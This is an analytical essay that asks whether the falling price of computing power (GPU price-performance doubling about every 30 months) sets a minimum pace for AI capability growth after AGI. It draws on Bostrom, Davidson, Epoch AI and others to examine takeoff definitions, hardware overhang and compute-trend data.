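# Compute doubling time as a lower bound on the growth of AI capability after AGI

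## What is being measured: compute, doubling times and takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. People disagree about how long it would last. Its length matters because a shorter takeoff would leave people less time to notice what is happening and respond.

One argument tries to set a minimum speed for takeoff based on the falling price of computing power. A fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every 30 months, so once human-level AI exists, the same money will run more AI systems or larger ones, and AI capability should grow at least that fast. The 30-month figure comes from *Trends in GPU price-performance*, where the research group Epoch AI found that the number of calculations per second a dollar of graphics chips buys doubled every 2.46 years. Several other quantities in AI have grown much faster, and some have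 similar names.

### Calculation and its price

AI models do their arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which computers store as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two of them is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act defines the term slightly more widely, as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers (European Commission, *Article 3*). Compute is the amount of calculation that computers do or could do, counted in FLOP. Some authors use the word more loosely. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) use it to mean chips, software and data centres.

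FLOP measure an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because their usual abbreviations (FLOP, FLOPS, FLOP/s) look so similar. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens them to a stock and a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP (10<sup>15</sup> FLOP) per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That machine would need nearly 16,000 years to do this much computation, and 100,000 of them running at full speed would need about 58 days.

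Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers, example by example, until it performs well. Inference compute is the calculation used to run the model afterwards. Training happens once per model, but every copy uses inference compute each time it answers a question. Extra inference compute can also improve the answers, because a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. A company whose compute doubles can therefore train a bigger model, run twice as many copies of its current one, or let each copy think for longer, and these options may not be equally valuable.

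Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar spent on chips buys. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), from the statistics site Our World in Data, divides each chip's speed by its price in 2024 dollars. It uses speeds at 32-bit precision, a standard format, so that old and new chips are comparable, although newer chips can often work faster in less precise formats. The 30-month doubling time is for price-performance, so a buyer's computing power doubles at that rate only if their budget stays the same. A company that spends ten times as much on chips as it did 30 months ago gets twenty times the computing power, but better chips account for only a factor of two.

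Better algorithms can also reduce the need for chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The compute needed to match AlexNet's score has since fallen about threefold a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. To estimate the recent growth of effective compute, the report multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. Only the factor of 1.5 corresponds to the 30-month trend, and it is a somewhat faster estimate, equivalent to a doubling about every 20 months.

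### From yearly growth to doubling time

Some sources give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time, the time that a quantity growing at a steady percentage rate takes to double. Converting between the two takes one line of algebra. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is *g<sup>t</sup>* times as large, and it has doubled when *g<sup>t</sup>* = 2. Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln 2 / ln *g* in years, or

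months to double = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor).

The doubling time in months is 8.32 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growth of 32 percent a year is a factor of 1.32, whose logarithm is 0.278, so the doubling time is 30 months. This is shorter than the three-plus years you would get by dividing 100 percent by 32 percent, because each year's growth builds on the last. A factor of 2.5 has a logarithm of 0.916 and a doubling time of about 9 months, and a factor of 5 has a logarithm of 1.609 and a doubling time of about 5 months.

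These three cases correspond to real quantities. The slowest is the 30-month trend. The other two come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, and the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Raising each yearly factor to the power 2.5 gives the growth over the same 30 months.

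| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Growth over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance (30-month trend) | 1.32 | 30 months | 2× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | about 9 months | about 10× |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | about 5 months | about 56× |

Over ten years, the quantity in the top row grows 16 times, and the one in the bottom row grows nearly ten million times. The bottom row grows so much faster because developers have been using more chips and training for longer, as well as buying better chips. The claims that "AI compute doubles every five months" and that it doubles every 30 months may both be true, but of different things. Identical growth figures can also measure different things. The 2.5 in the middle row is growth in the computing power sold, whereas the 2.5 that Genewein and colleagues use is growth in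 money spent.

### Where takeoff begins and ends

The claim about a minimum pace applies after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as people can. Cognitive tasks, such as programming or writing, consist of processing information, solving problems and making decisions rather than doing physical work.

There is less agreement on which people the AI has to match. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at a well-educated adult and scores AI systems on ten areas of human cognition, each worth 10 percent. On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) reached 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57 percent. Both models are old by now, but the unevenness of GPT-5's scores still matters. It had full marks in mathematics and zero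 for storing new long-term memories. Such an AI can be far ahead of people in some areas and still fall short of AGI because it lacks one ability. Genewein and colleagues accordingly expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives. Under a stricter definition, AGI arrives later, and less of the growth in capability remains to be measured after it.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than large human organisations, in almost every field. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead compares AI with individuals. It defines superintelligence as AI whose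 lead over the best humans, in nearly every kind of cognitive work, is twice as large as their own lead over the median professional. AI could meet one of these definitions years before the other.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to go from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries and a moderate one takes months or years, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the duration of a fast one as minutes, hours or days.

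Later authors measure takeoff from different starting points. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate 100 percent. Davidson's longer report for the funder Open Philanthropy also requires enough compute to run a copy of the AI in place of every human who does those tasks. The AI Futures Project starts from an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of an AI company. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts from AI that fully automates AI research, and estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten from there, or 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at the recent pace. How long that improvement would take depends on how fast software progresses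 after that point.

Estimates of how long takeoff will last depend on the chosen endpoints, even when one person makes all the estimates. Davidson gives about even odds that automation will go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in the economy in less than three years. For AI research alone, the odds are about 30 percent, because AI research is likely to be well on the way to automation before the wider economy reaches 20 percent. Davidson's best guess is that going from AGI to superintelligence will take less than a year, unless people choose to go slower.

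Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI can do, from impact takeoff, which concerns what it has changed. He guesses that businesses would need around ten years to adopt AI across most of the economy, even if the capability arrived in three. The claim about a 30-month minimum concerns capability after AGI, so only the period from AGI to superintelligence can test it. Neither slow adoption by businesses nor fast progress before AGI is evidence for or against it.

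### A floor and a forecast

A floor is a lower bound, a rate that growth will supposedly not fall below. A forecast is a judgement about what will probably happen, and a good one includes odds. Davidson gives odds of about 25 percent that going from 20 to 100 percent of economic tasks will take less than a year, 50 percent for less than three years and 80 percent for less than ten. If it takes twelve, that one outcome will make the forecast look worse but can't refute it, because Davidson left about a 20 percent chance of its taking ten years or more. Forecasters can also revise their forecasts. The AI Futures Project notes that Davidson's model, with its original settings, put AGI in 2040, and that compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than those settings implied. With newer data, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

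A lower bound allows no such exceptions. If capability is supposed to double at least once every 30 months after AGI, a single 30-month period without a doubling makes the claim false, even if earlier growth was faster. This is true whether the slowdown comes from a law of physics or a blockade of chip factories. A defender can add conditions, such as steady budgets and continued improvement in chips. These make the claim harder to falsify but also less useful, because anyone relying on it must forecast whether the conditions will hold.

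The length of the period measured also matters. In Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which averages over all the AI chips bought in each quarter, price-performance rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024. At that rate, doubling takes nearly twelve years. Then a new generation of chips came to dominate the market, and price-performance roughly doubled within a year. These figures describe chips before AGI, so they don't disprove any claim about capability after it. They do show that a lower bound on growth has no realistic chance of holding at every moment, though one might hold over a fairly long period.

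Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but this is weak evidence for a lower bound because spending also rose steeply, and the trend does not show what would happen if the spending stopped. It is also unclear what a doubling of capability would mean, since capability has no agreed unit, whereas price-performance is measured in operations per dollar. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. If the growth were linear, each doubling of capability would take longer than the last.

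The floor is compatible with fast progress, though it would matter most if takeoff were slow. If Davidson is right that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year, the 30-month trend would add less than a third to the computing power a dollar of chips buys in that time, and nearly all of the growth would have to come from other sources.

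## The argument that hardware sets a minimum pace

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave an early and clear version of the argument. Most of the paper estimates when computers will match the processing power of the human brain, which Bostrom puts at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Only a few paragraphs discuss what would happen after that.

Suppose AI reaches human level, and from then on nobody improves its software and it learns no new skills, but chips keep getting faster. Bostrom took processor speed to double every 18 months, so 18 months later the same program on new hardware would think twice as fast. After a few doublings it would be a "weak superintelligence", a mind with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. A strong superintelligence would also be qualitatively better than a human mind, which would require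 changing its design. If "a few" doublings means three, the AI would be eight times as fast after four and a half years, or after seven and a half if speed doubled every 30 months.

The argument gives a minimum because it relies only on faster chips and leaves out other sources of progress. Bostrom expected AI to help build better AI, and expected funding to rise once human-level AI made further improvements more valuable. Once one AI system had mastered a field, others could also load its program or trained network and skip the training.

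One step in the argument, that better hardware makes the same mind think faster, is weaker now than it was in 1998. Back then, a new processor usually ran an old program faster. Clock speeds mostly stopped rising in about 2004, and since then much of the gain has come from doing more operations in parallel. Bostrom had already suggested restating Moore's law, the rule of thumb about the steady improvement of chips, as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, and the 30-month trend is for this quantity. Twice the compute per dollar lets the owner run twice as many copies of a mind for the same money, but it doesn't always make one mind think twice as fast, because a program that must finish each step before starting the next can't spread those steps over more chips.

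### Four premises

With price-performance in place of processor speed, the argument has four premises:

1. The compute that a dollar buys keeps doubling at least every 30 months.
2. Spending on compute for AI does not fall.
3. AI systems can use the extra compute.
4. Capability rises at least in proportion to compute.

If all four hold after AGI, capability doubles at least every 30 months.

Compute is spending multiplied by compute per dollar, so the premises about prices and spending together give a lower bound on compute. The actual amount may be higher, because spending may rise. Software quality has a lower bound too, because developers may improve the software and can go back to the old version if their changes make it worse.

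The argument needs the premises about using compute and about what it adds to get from compute to capability. They make it plausible that capability keeps up with compute, but they are judgements about how AI works and are not supported by a price trend. If capability grew only with the square root of compute, it would take five years to double, while compute would double every 30 months.

Whether faster hardware guarantees growth in capability depends on what counts as capability. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, takes the "effective intelligence" of an AI to be proportional to the fast hardware it runs on, so chips twice as fast would double it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so an AI that merely runs faster is no more intelligent. The argument for a minimum pace therefore needs a definition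 of capability that includes how much work an AI does and how quickly.

The size of the minimum also depends heavily on the assumption that software does not improve. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar case in which spending need not grow but algorithms keep improving. They conclude that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. On the 30-month trend alone, it would still cost about $190 million.

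### Faster minds, more copies or larger models

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with compute. Extra compute can go toward faster thinking, more copies or a larger model, and most of the advantages each come mainly from one of these uses.

Two of the six are kinds of speed. AI can take in and put out information faster than people can (current language models read several books in seconds), and more compute can speed up its internal processing, either by running a chain of steps faster or by running more steps in parallel. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks how this would affect the quality of decisions. An AI that speeds up while its surroundings don't has longer to think between observations, so it should decide better. But it also gets less new information for each hour of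 its own thinking, and there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed set of facts. If a whole simulated world sped up along with its inhabitants, they wouldn't notice.

More compute also helps only if the program uses it well. Hutter points out that some AI algorithms, given enough compute, reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who already knows the best strategy gains nothing from a faster computer. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, the algorithms tend to stop improving before they reach the best possible answer.

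*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects, adapting a point from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects speed to create new abilities. It is less effective against Bostrom's argument, which starts from an AI that already has human abilities, including the ability to play chess, and would use them faster on faster chips.

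Copying is simpler, since each copy can run the old program at the old speed. Three more of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list help with copying. People can duplicate an AI exactly, including everything it has learned. They can move it to a better or cheaper computer, perhaps even while it is running. The copies can also share what they learn, in some cases by pooling the adjustments that training makes to their networks.

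Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that running more copies of an AI doesn't make any one copy cleverer, but they find it hard to deny that millions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than today's hardware allows, would amount to superintelligence. Hutter is less sure. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that this continues as the group grows, and Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how good it is. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community because they aren't single minds and do many things worse than one person does. The scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example. On that definition, a crowd of human-level AIs of any size isn't a superintelligence unless it works as one mind.

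The remaining advantage is memory. An AI can hold far more in mind at once than a person can, and can memorise large parts of the internet. Larger models can store more, and building them is the use of compute most likely to make a single AI smarter. But a larger model has to be trained, usually on more data, so better chips alone don't provide one. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. A defender of the argument who wants to assume as little as possible should therefore count only speed and copies.

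MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take a similarly cautious approach to AI research. They assume that every gain goes into running more AIs of the same ability, which they expect to underestimate growth because people could instead run fewer, smarter ones. Their baseline is still growth of at least 25-fold a year, because it includes better software and many more chips. They estimate that cheaper chips contribute only about 1.35-fold a year, which is close to the 30-month trend.

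### Ten years of doublings

After ten years of the 30-month trend, a fixed budget buys 16 times as much compute. Suppose the owner of the first AGI can afford to run 1,000 copies at human speed, and keeps spending the same amount on up-to-date hardware. The table shows what happens if all the extra compute goes into speed, or all into more copies.

| Years after AGI | Compute for the same money | 1,000 copies do a year's thinking in | Or copies at human speed |
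|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12 months | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 2× | 6 months | 2,000 |
| 5 | 4× | 3 months | 4,000 |
| 7.5 | 8× | 6½ weeks | 8,000 |
| 10 | 16× | 23 days | 16,000 |

The owner could also split the gains and run 4,000 copies at four times human speed. Over the decade, the budget pays for about 54 years' worth of thinking at the starting rate, against ten if chips had stopped improving. (The sum is 2.5 / ln 2, or 3.6 years, multiplied by 15.) Only the thinking speeds up, so a chemical reaction or a clinical trial takes as long as before. With Bostrom's 18-month doublings, the growth over the decade would be about 100-fold instead of 16-fold.

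Whether a factor of 16 is enough for superintelligence depends heavily on how many copies of the first AGI its owner can run. Genewein and colleagues propose that a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. An owner who starts with 1,000 copies would have 16,000 after ten years of the trend, which approaches that number, though the copies may not be experts and may not coordinate well. If running one copy at human speed initially takes the owner's whole budget, the same growth gives only 16 copies.

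### When hardware sets the actual pace

Some people go further and think that AI would improve at roughly the pace of hardware. Sandberg, summarising a talk given with the researcher Carl Shulman, explains when this would be true. If hardware is the obstacle to AGI, researchers will build AGI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The first AGI will take up nearly all of that computer, leaving little room for more copies, so growth will start at about the pace of Moore's law. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, they will have enough spare hardware, known as a hardware overhang, to run many copies or very fast ones straight away.

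In 2010 Sandberg leaned towards software as the obstacle, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in AI. Chalmers also thought software was the bigger bottleneck. Sandberg's evidence now looks dated. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent success of AI to larger models, more data and more compute, which makes it more plausible than it was in 2010 that hardware is the bottleneck.

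One version of this argument is nicknamed "Moof", which is "foom" backwards. Foom is slang for an AI improving itself from human level to overwhelming superiority within days or even minutes. In the Moof scenario, a large company spends five years training the first human-level AI, which starts out about as intelligent as a five-year-old child. It runs at roughly human speed on hardware costing more than $10 million, then gets faster as chips improve. A few years later, anyone can access a human-level assistant on their phone. The upheaval is still great, but it takes years rather than weeks.

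Cheaper chips alone probably wouldn't deliver that assistant on time. If the cost of compute halves every 30 months, a machine that costs $10 million would still cost $2.5 million five years later. Even Moof seems to need better software, or many users sharing each machine.

The case for Moof starts from the history of invention. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and several societies invented writing independently, which suggests that breakthroughs depend more on the right conditions than on a lone genius. If the missing condition for AGI is computing power, its methods will be well known before anyone can afford to use them at human level, and companies will already be using them in weaker AI and will have found most of the easy improvements.

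Critics reply that the missing condition could just as well be an idea. Ancient Greeks with fast computers would still have had to invent probability theory before they could build much of modern AI. Critics also doubt that the easy improvements would run out just as AI reached human level. In chess, for example, human programmers kept improving programs that already played as well as people.

Another objection is that training an AI takes much more compute than running it. Suppose that chips double in speed every 18 months and a developer always owns the newest machine at a fixed price. Because earlier machines were slower, today's machine could redo all the computing the developer has ever done in about 2.2 years (1.5 / ln 2). If training an AI takes 20 years of experience at human speed, it can only have finished if the machine runs the AI at about nine times human speed. If the developer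 had to train 100 versions to get one that works, the machine can run the finished AI at about 900 times human speed, or perhaps run 900 copies. With 30-month doublings, the total is 3.6 years and the factors are about 5.5 and 550.

Defenders of Moof answer that 20 years is too long, since people spend much of their youth asleep or watching television. They have a point, because the surplus would disappear if three years of experience were enough and the first attempt worked. But if it took 100 attempts, the machine could still run the AI at about 80 times human speed. I expect many attempts, given how much trial and error AI development involves today.

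A surplus of this kind would cause a single jump in capability when AGI arrives. Growth could still follow the price of chips afterwards, so the jump is consistent with the lower bound. But the jump could take AI well past human level before the 30-month trend had added anything.

Even without a surplus, hardware sets the pace only once spending has stopped growing. Suppose the hardware for one AGI costs $100 million and a government is willing to spend $100 billion. If the chips are available, it can run 1,000 copies at today's prices, which is about ten doublings. With a fixed budget, ten doublings would take 25 years on the 30-month trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs, probably well within a decade. If AGI arrives early in that expansion, cheaper chips will account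 for only a small part of the growth that follows.

The argument fits best if AGI arrives at the end of the expansion, when running it already takes the largest computers anyone is willing to pay for. Its owners could then get more compute only as chips became cheaper, so if software did not improve, compute would grow at the 30-month pace. This requires that money is the limit and that the owners keep spending at the peak level, even in years when returns are disappointing. If electricity runs out first, growth would depend on compute per watt, which need not improve at the same rate as compute per dollar.

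## How fast compute has grown: chips, spending and training runs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when AI might match people, using brains and evolution as guides to how much compute that would take. The estimate depended partly on how quickly compute would get cheaper. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double roughly every 2.5 years around 2025, the same 30-month trend that Epoch AI measured two years later. This was slower than the one to two years typical until the mid-2000s, and faster than the three to four years Cotra gave for 2008 to 2018. The assumption was about the price of compute, not how fast AI itself must improve.

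### The price of a calculation

For its 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two lists of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images that also suit AI because both jobs consist of many simple calculations done side by side. Removing duplicates and chips from before 2006 left 470 GPUs, which AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch divided each GPU's top speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and fitted an exponential trend to the results. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

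The doubling time depends on which chips are counted. For 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it was 2.07 years, but the interval (1.54 to 3.13) includes the figure for all chips. Epoch AI suspects that part of the difference comes from laboratories spending more on top chips over time, which would make their chips seem to improve faster than hardware in general. For the 57 GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in the month of their release, the doubling time was 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52), significantly slower than for all chips. Over a decade, doubling every 2.07 years gives 28-fold growth, and doubling every 2.95 years gives 10-fold. Epoch AI considers doubling times under two years or over three implausible, and prefers 2.5.

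For a lower bound, the slowest of these figures may be the most relevant. In the argument, an owner spends a fixed sum on up-to-date hardware and would presumably pick the chips that offer the best value. Based on the 2022 data, that owner's compute would have doubled about every 35 months.

Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, mostly from smaller datasets. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) later added support for the 30-month figure. It covers 102 Nvidia data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, with prices for about two-thirds of them. Speed per dollar rose 31 percent a year in 32-bit arithmetic, doubling about every 30 months. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is more common in AI, it rose 41 percent a year, doubling every two years. Adjusting prices for inflation, which the study did not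 do, would make both trends slightly faster.

### Chips on sale and chips people buy

More recent growth looks faster. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance rose 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, which means a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years.

This estimate uses a different method. In the 2022 study every model of chip counted once, whether it sold in the hundreds or the millions. The new one weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold and divides by their total price:

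price-performance = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold).

The totals cover 24 types of chip. The result is what the average dollar bought, so it can rise when buyers switch from older chips to newer ones, even if no chip gets better or cheaper.

Most of the recent rise in performance per dollar came from buyers switching to newer chips. In early 2023, they spent about two-thirds of their money on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. By the last quarter of 2025, they spent more than half on the newer GB300, which offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did that year. Falling prices had raised the H100's own performance per dollar by only a quarter over the same period. On average, the performance per dollar of purchased chips rose 23 percent from 2023 to 2024 and 91 percent from 2024 to 2025.

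Three years with one big jump near the end are weak evidence for a lasting change of pace. If the period had ended in the middle of 2024, the trend would have looked much slower than a doubling every 30 months. The 2022 estimate is older, but it covers 15 years and many generations of chips, so it is the safer basis for a lower bound.

The average also depends on who buys the chips. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use and have partners manufacture them, so Epoch AI counts roughly their production cost. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but an outside customer would probably pay more for it. If Nvidia cut its margins, price-performance would make a one-time jump without any advance in technology.

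### What speed per dollar leaves out

All these estimates use the top speed on a chip's specification sheet. Real programs run slower, and how much slower depends on the software, the chip's memory and the connections between chips.

Both estimates also leave out the speed AI developers gain by switching to shorter number formats. A 16-bit number takes up half the space of a 32-bit one but is less precise. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have found that they can often accept the loss of precision. The 2022 study used 32-bit speeds throughout its main analysis, so a developer who switched to 16 bits got an extra gain on top of the 30-month trend. The newer estimate multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

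Developers can halve the number of bits used for each number only a few times. Del Sozzo and colleagues raise this objection to Huang's law, a claim about the speed of GPUs named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. One version of it puts the gain from 2016 to 2024 at 1,000-fold, but compares 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the new one, which would account for about a factor of four. The new chip's figure also assumes a shortcut for data that contain many zeros, which adds at most another factor of two. Without these, the gain in speed per chip is about 125-fold, which is still very fast, but the new chip costs far more. Epoch AI also found that new number formats took three to four years to be widely adopted in past cycles.

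Memory is a more serious problem for the argument. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory a dollar buys on Nvidia's data-centre chips grew only about 9 percent a year, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can fetch per second, grew about 8 percent a year per dollar. At those rates, memory per dollar takes about eight years to double and bandwidth per dollar takes about nine. A language model's chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory to write each new piece of text, so they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The cautious version of the argument relies on running more copies of an AI, or faster ones, and memory tends to limit this kind of work. An owner whose chips are usually waiting for data would not get twice the work from the same budget every 30 months.

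Yet the capacity to run AI has recently grown faster than raw speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that chips' total capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, grew 4.6-fold while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also note in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more than FLOP per second would suggest. Li's figures cover total capacity over a single year, so they don't establish a faster trend in capacity per dollar. But they make it hard to assume that slow progress in memory puts a fixed limit on inference.

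Epoch AI's recent price estimates cover the chip or the module it sits on, but not the rest of the server or the network. The network matters because a large model is spread over many chips that exchange data as they work. Epoch AI's figures for whole AI supercomputers provide a rough check. The supercomputers' performance doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13, so performance per dollar doubled about every 29 months (1 / (1/9 − 1/13)). Both inputs are rounded to the nearest month, so the true answer could be anywhere from about 23 to 40 months. Still, the 29-month estimate is close to the trend for single chips, and there is no sign that the rest of the machine has held price-performance far below that trend.

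### Training runs before and after deep learning

For most of the history of AI, bigger budgets added little to the growth of training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of 121 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Until about 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, with an estimated range of 17 to 29, close to the pace of Moore's law. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 19 systems across six decades.

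OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* includes a similar result, a doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012. AI funding has gone through several booms and busts, but OpenAI found no sign of them in the compute that researchers used. This modestly supports the argument about a minimum pace, since compute kept growing with the hardware even when enthusiasm for AI collapsed. But early training runs were small enough that a laboratory could keep up with the trend by buying a new computer now and then, whereas today's developers would have to keep spending billions of dollars.

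Training compute began to grow faster around 2010 to 2012 with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and runs well on GPUs. In the original 2018 version of its analysis, OpenAI found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself to play Go. This growth came mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most notable results used one to eight GPUs.

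OpenAI estimated a system's training compute in two ways. The first multiplies the number of operations in a single training example by the number of examples. The second multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the fraction of top speed they probably reached. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days, the first method gives 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and the second gives about 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>, assuming the GPUs ran at a third of their top speed. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure 300,000-fold growth. It counted each addition or multiplication as one operation in any number format, according to the chart's caption, which AI Impacts reproduces. Some of the growth may therefore reflect a move to lower-precision number formats.

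The larger problem was that OpenAI's trend rested on only 15 systems, as Sevilla and colleagues point out, and ended with an exceptional one, AlphaGo Zero. With many more systems, they found that compute doubled every 4 to 9 months after 2010, with a central estimate of just under 6. They analysed 16 very large systems separately, beginning with an earlier version of AlphaGo in 2015, and found that compute for those doubled about every 10 months. Alex Lyzhov had compared AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of 2017, with the language model GPT-3, the largest of 2020. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute, so Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. AlphaGo Zero strongly affected both OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months and Lyzhov's of more than two years, because it came at the end of OpenAI's period and the start of Lyzhov's.

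Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with three times as much data and estimated that training compute was growing four to five times a year. It tested this rate on models whose training compute it had estimated separately. At that rate, starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken between 1 and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is a weaker test than a real prediction, because Epoch AI based the growth rate partly on the same models. Using only data from before GPT-3, the method would have given a growth rate between three and seven times a year.

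### The six-fold gap

A 30-month doubling time is reasonable for price-performance, but the training compute of leading language models has doubled about six times as fast since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that this compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six times, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months.

There is less evidence for the most recent part of the training trend. Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That is 1,600-fold growth in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year, near the bottom of the interval. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, developers would have needed a run more than eight times as large by November 2026. They may have done one without disclosing its size, since AI companies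 often don't publish enough for others to estimate their compute.

The gap between the two trends comes mostly from spending. A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run, and Epoch AI measured how much each of these has contributed since 2018:

| Part of training compute | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
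| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three parts multiply. Together they give growth of 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly for the same models, because Epoch AI lacks some figures for some models. Chips may also have spent more of their time doing useful work. In the 22 models with data on this, the fraction of top speed that the chips reached rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

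Better chips thus account for roughly a quarter of the growth. That share is based on speed per chip, so it overstates the effect of falling prices, because faster chips cost more. The GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

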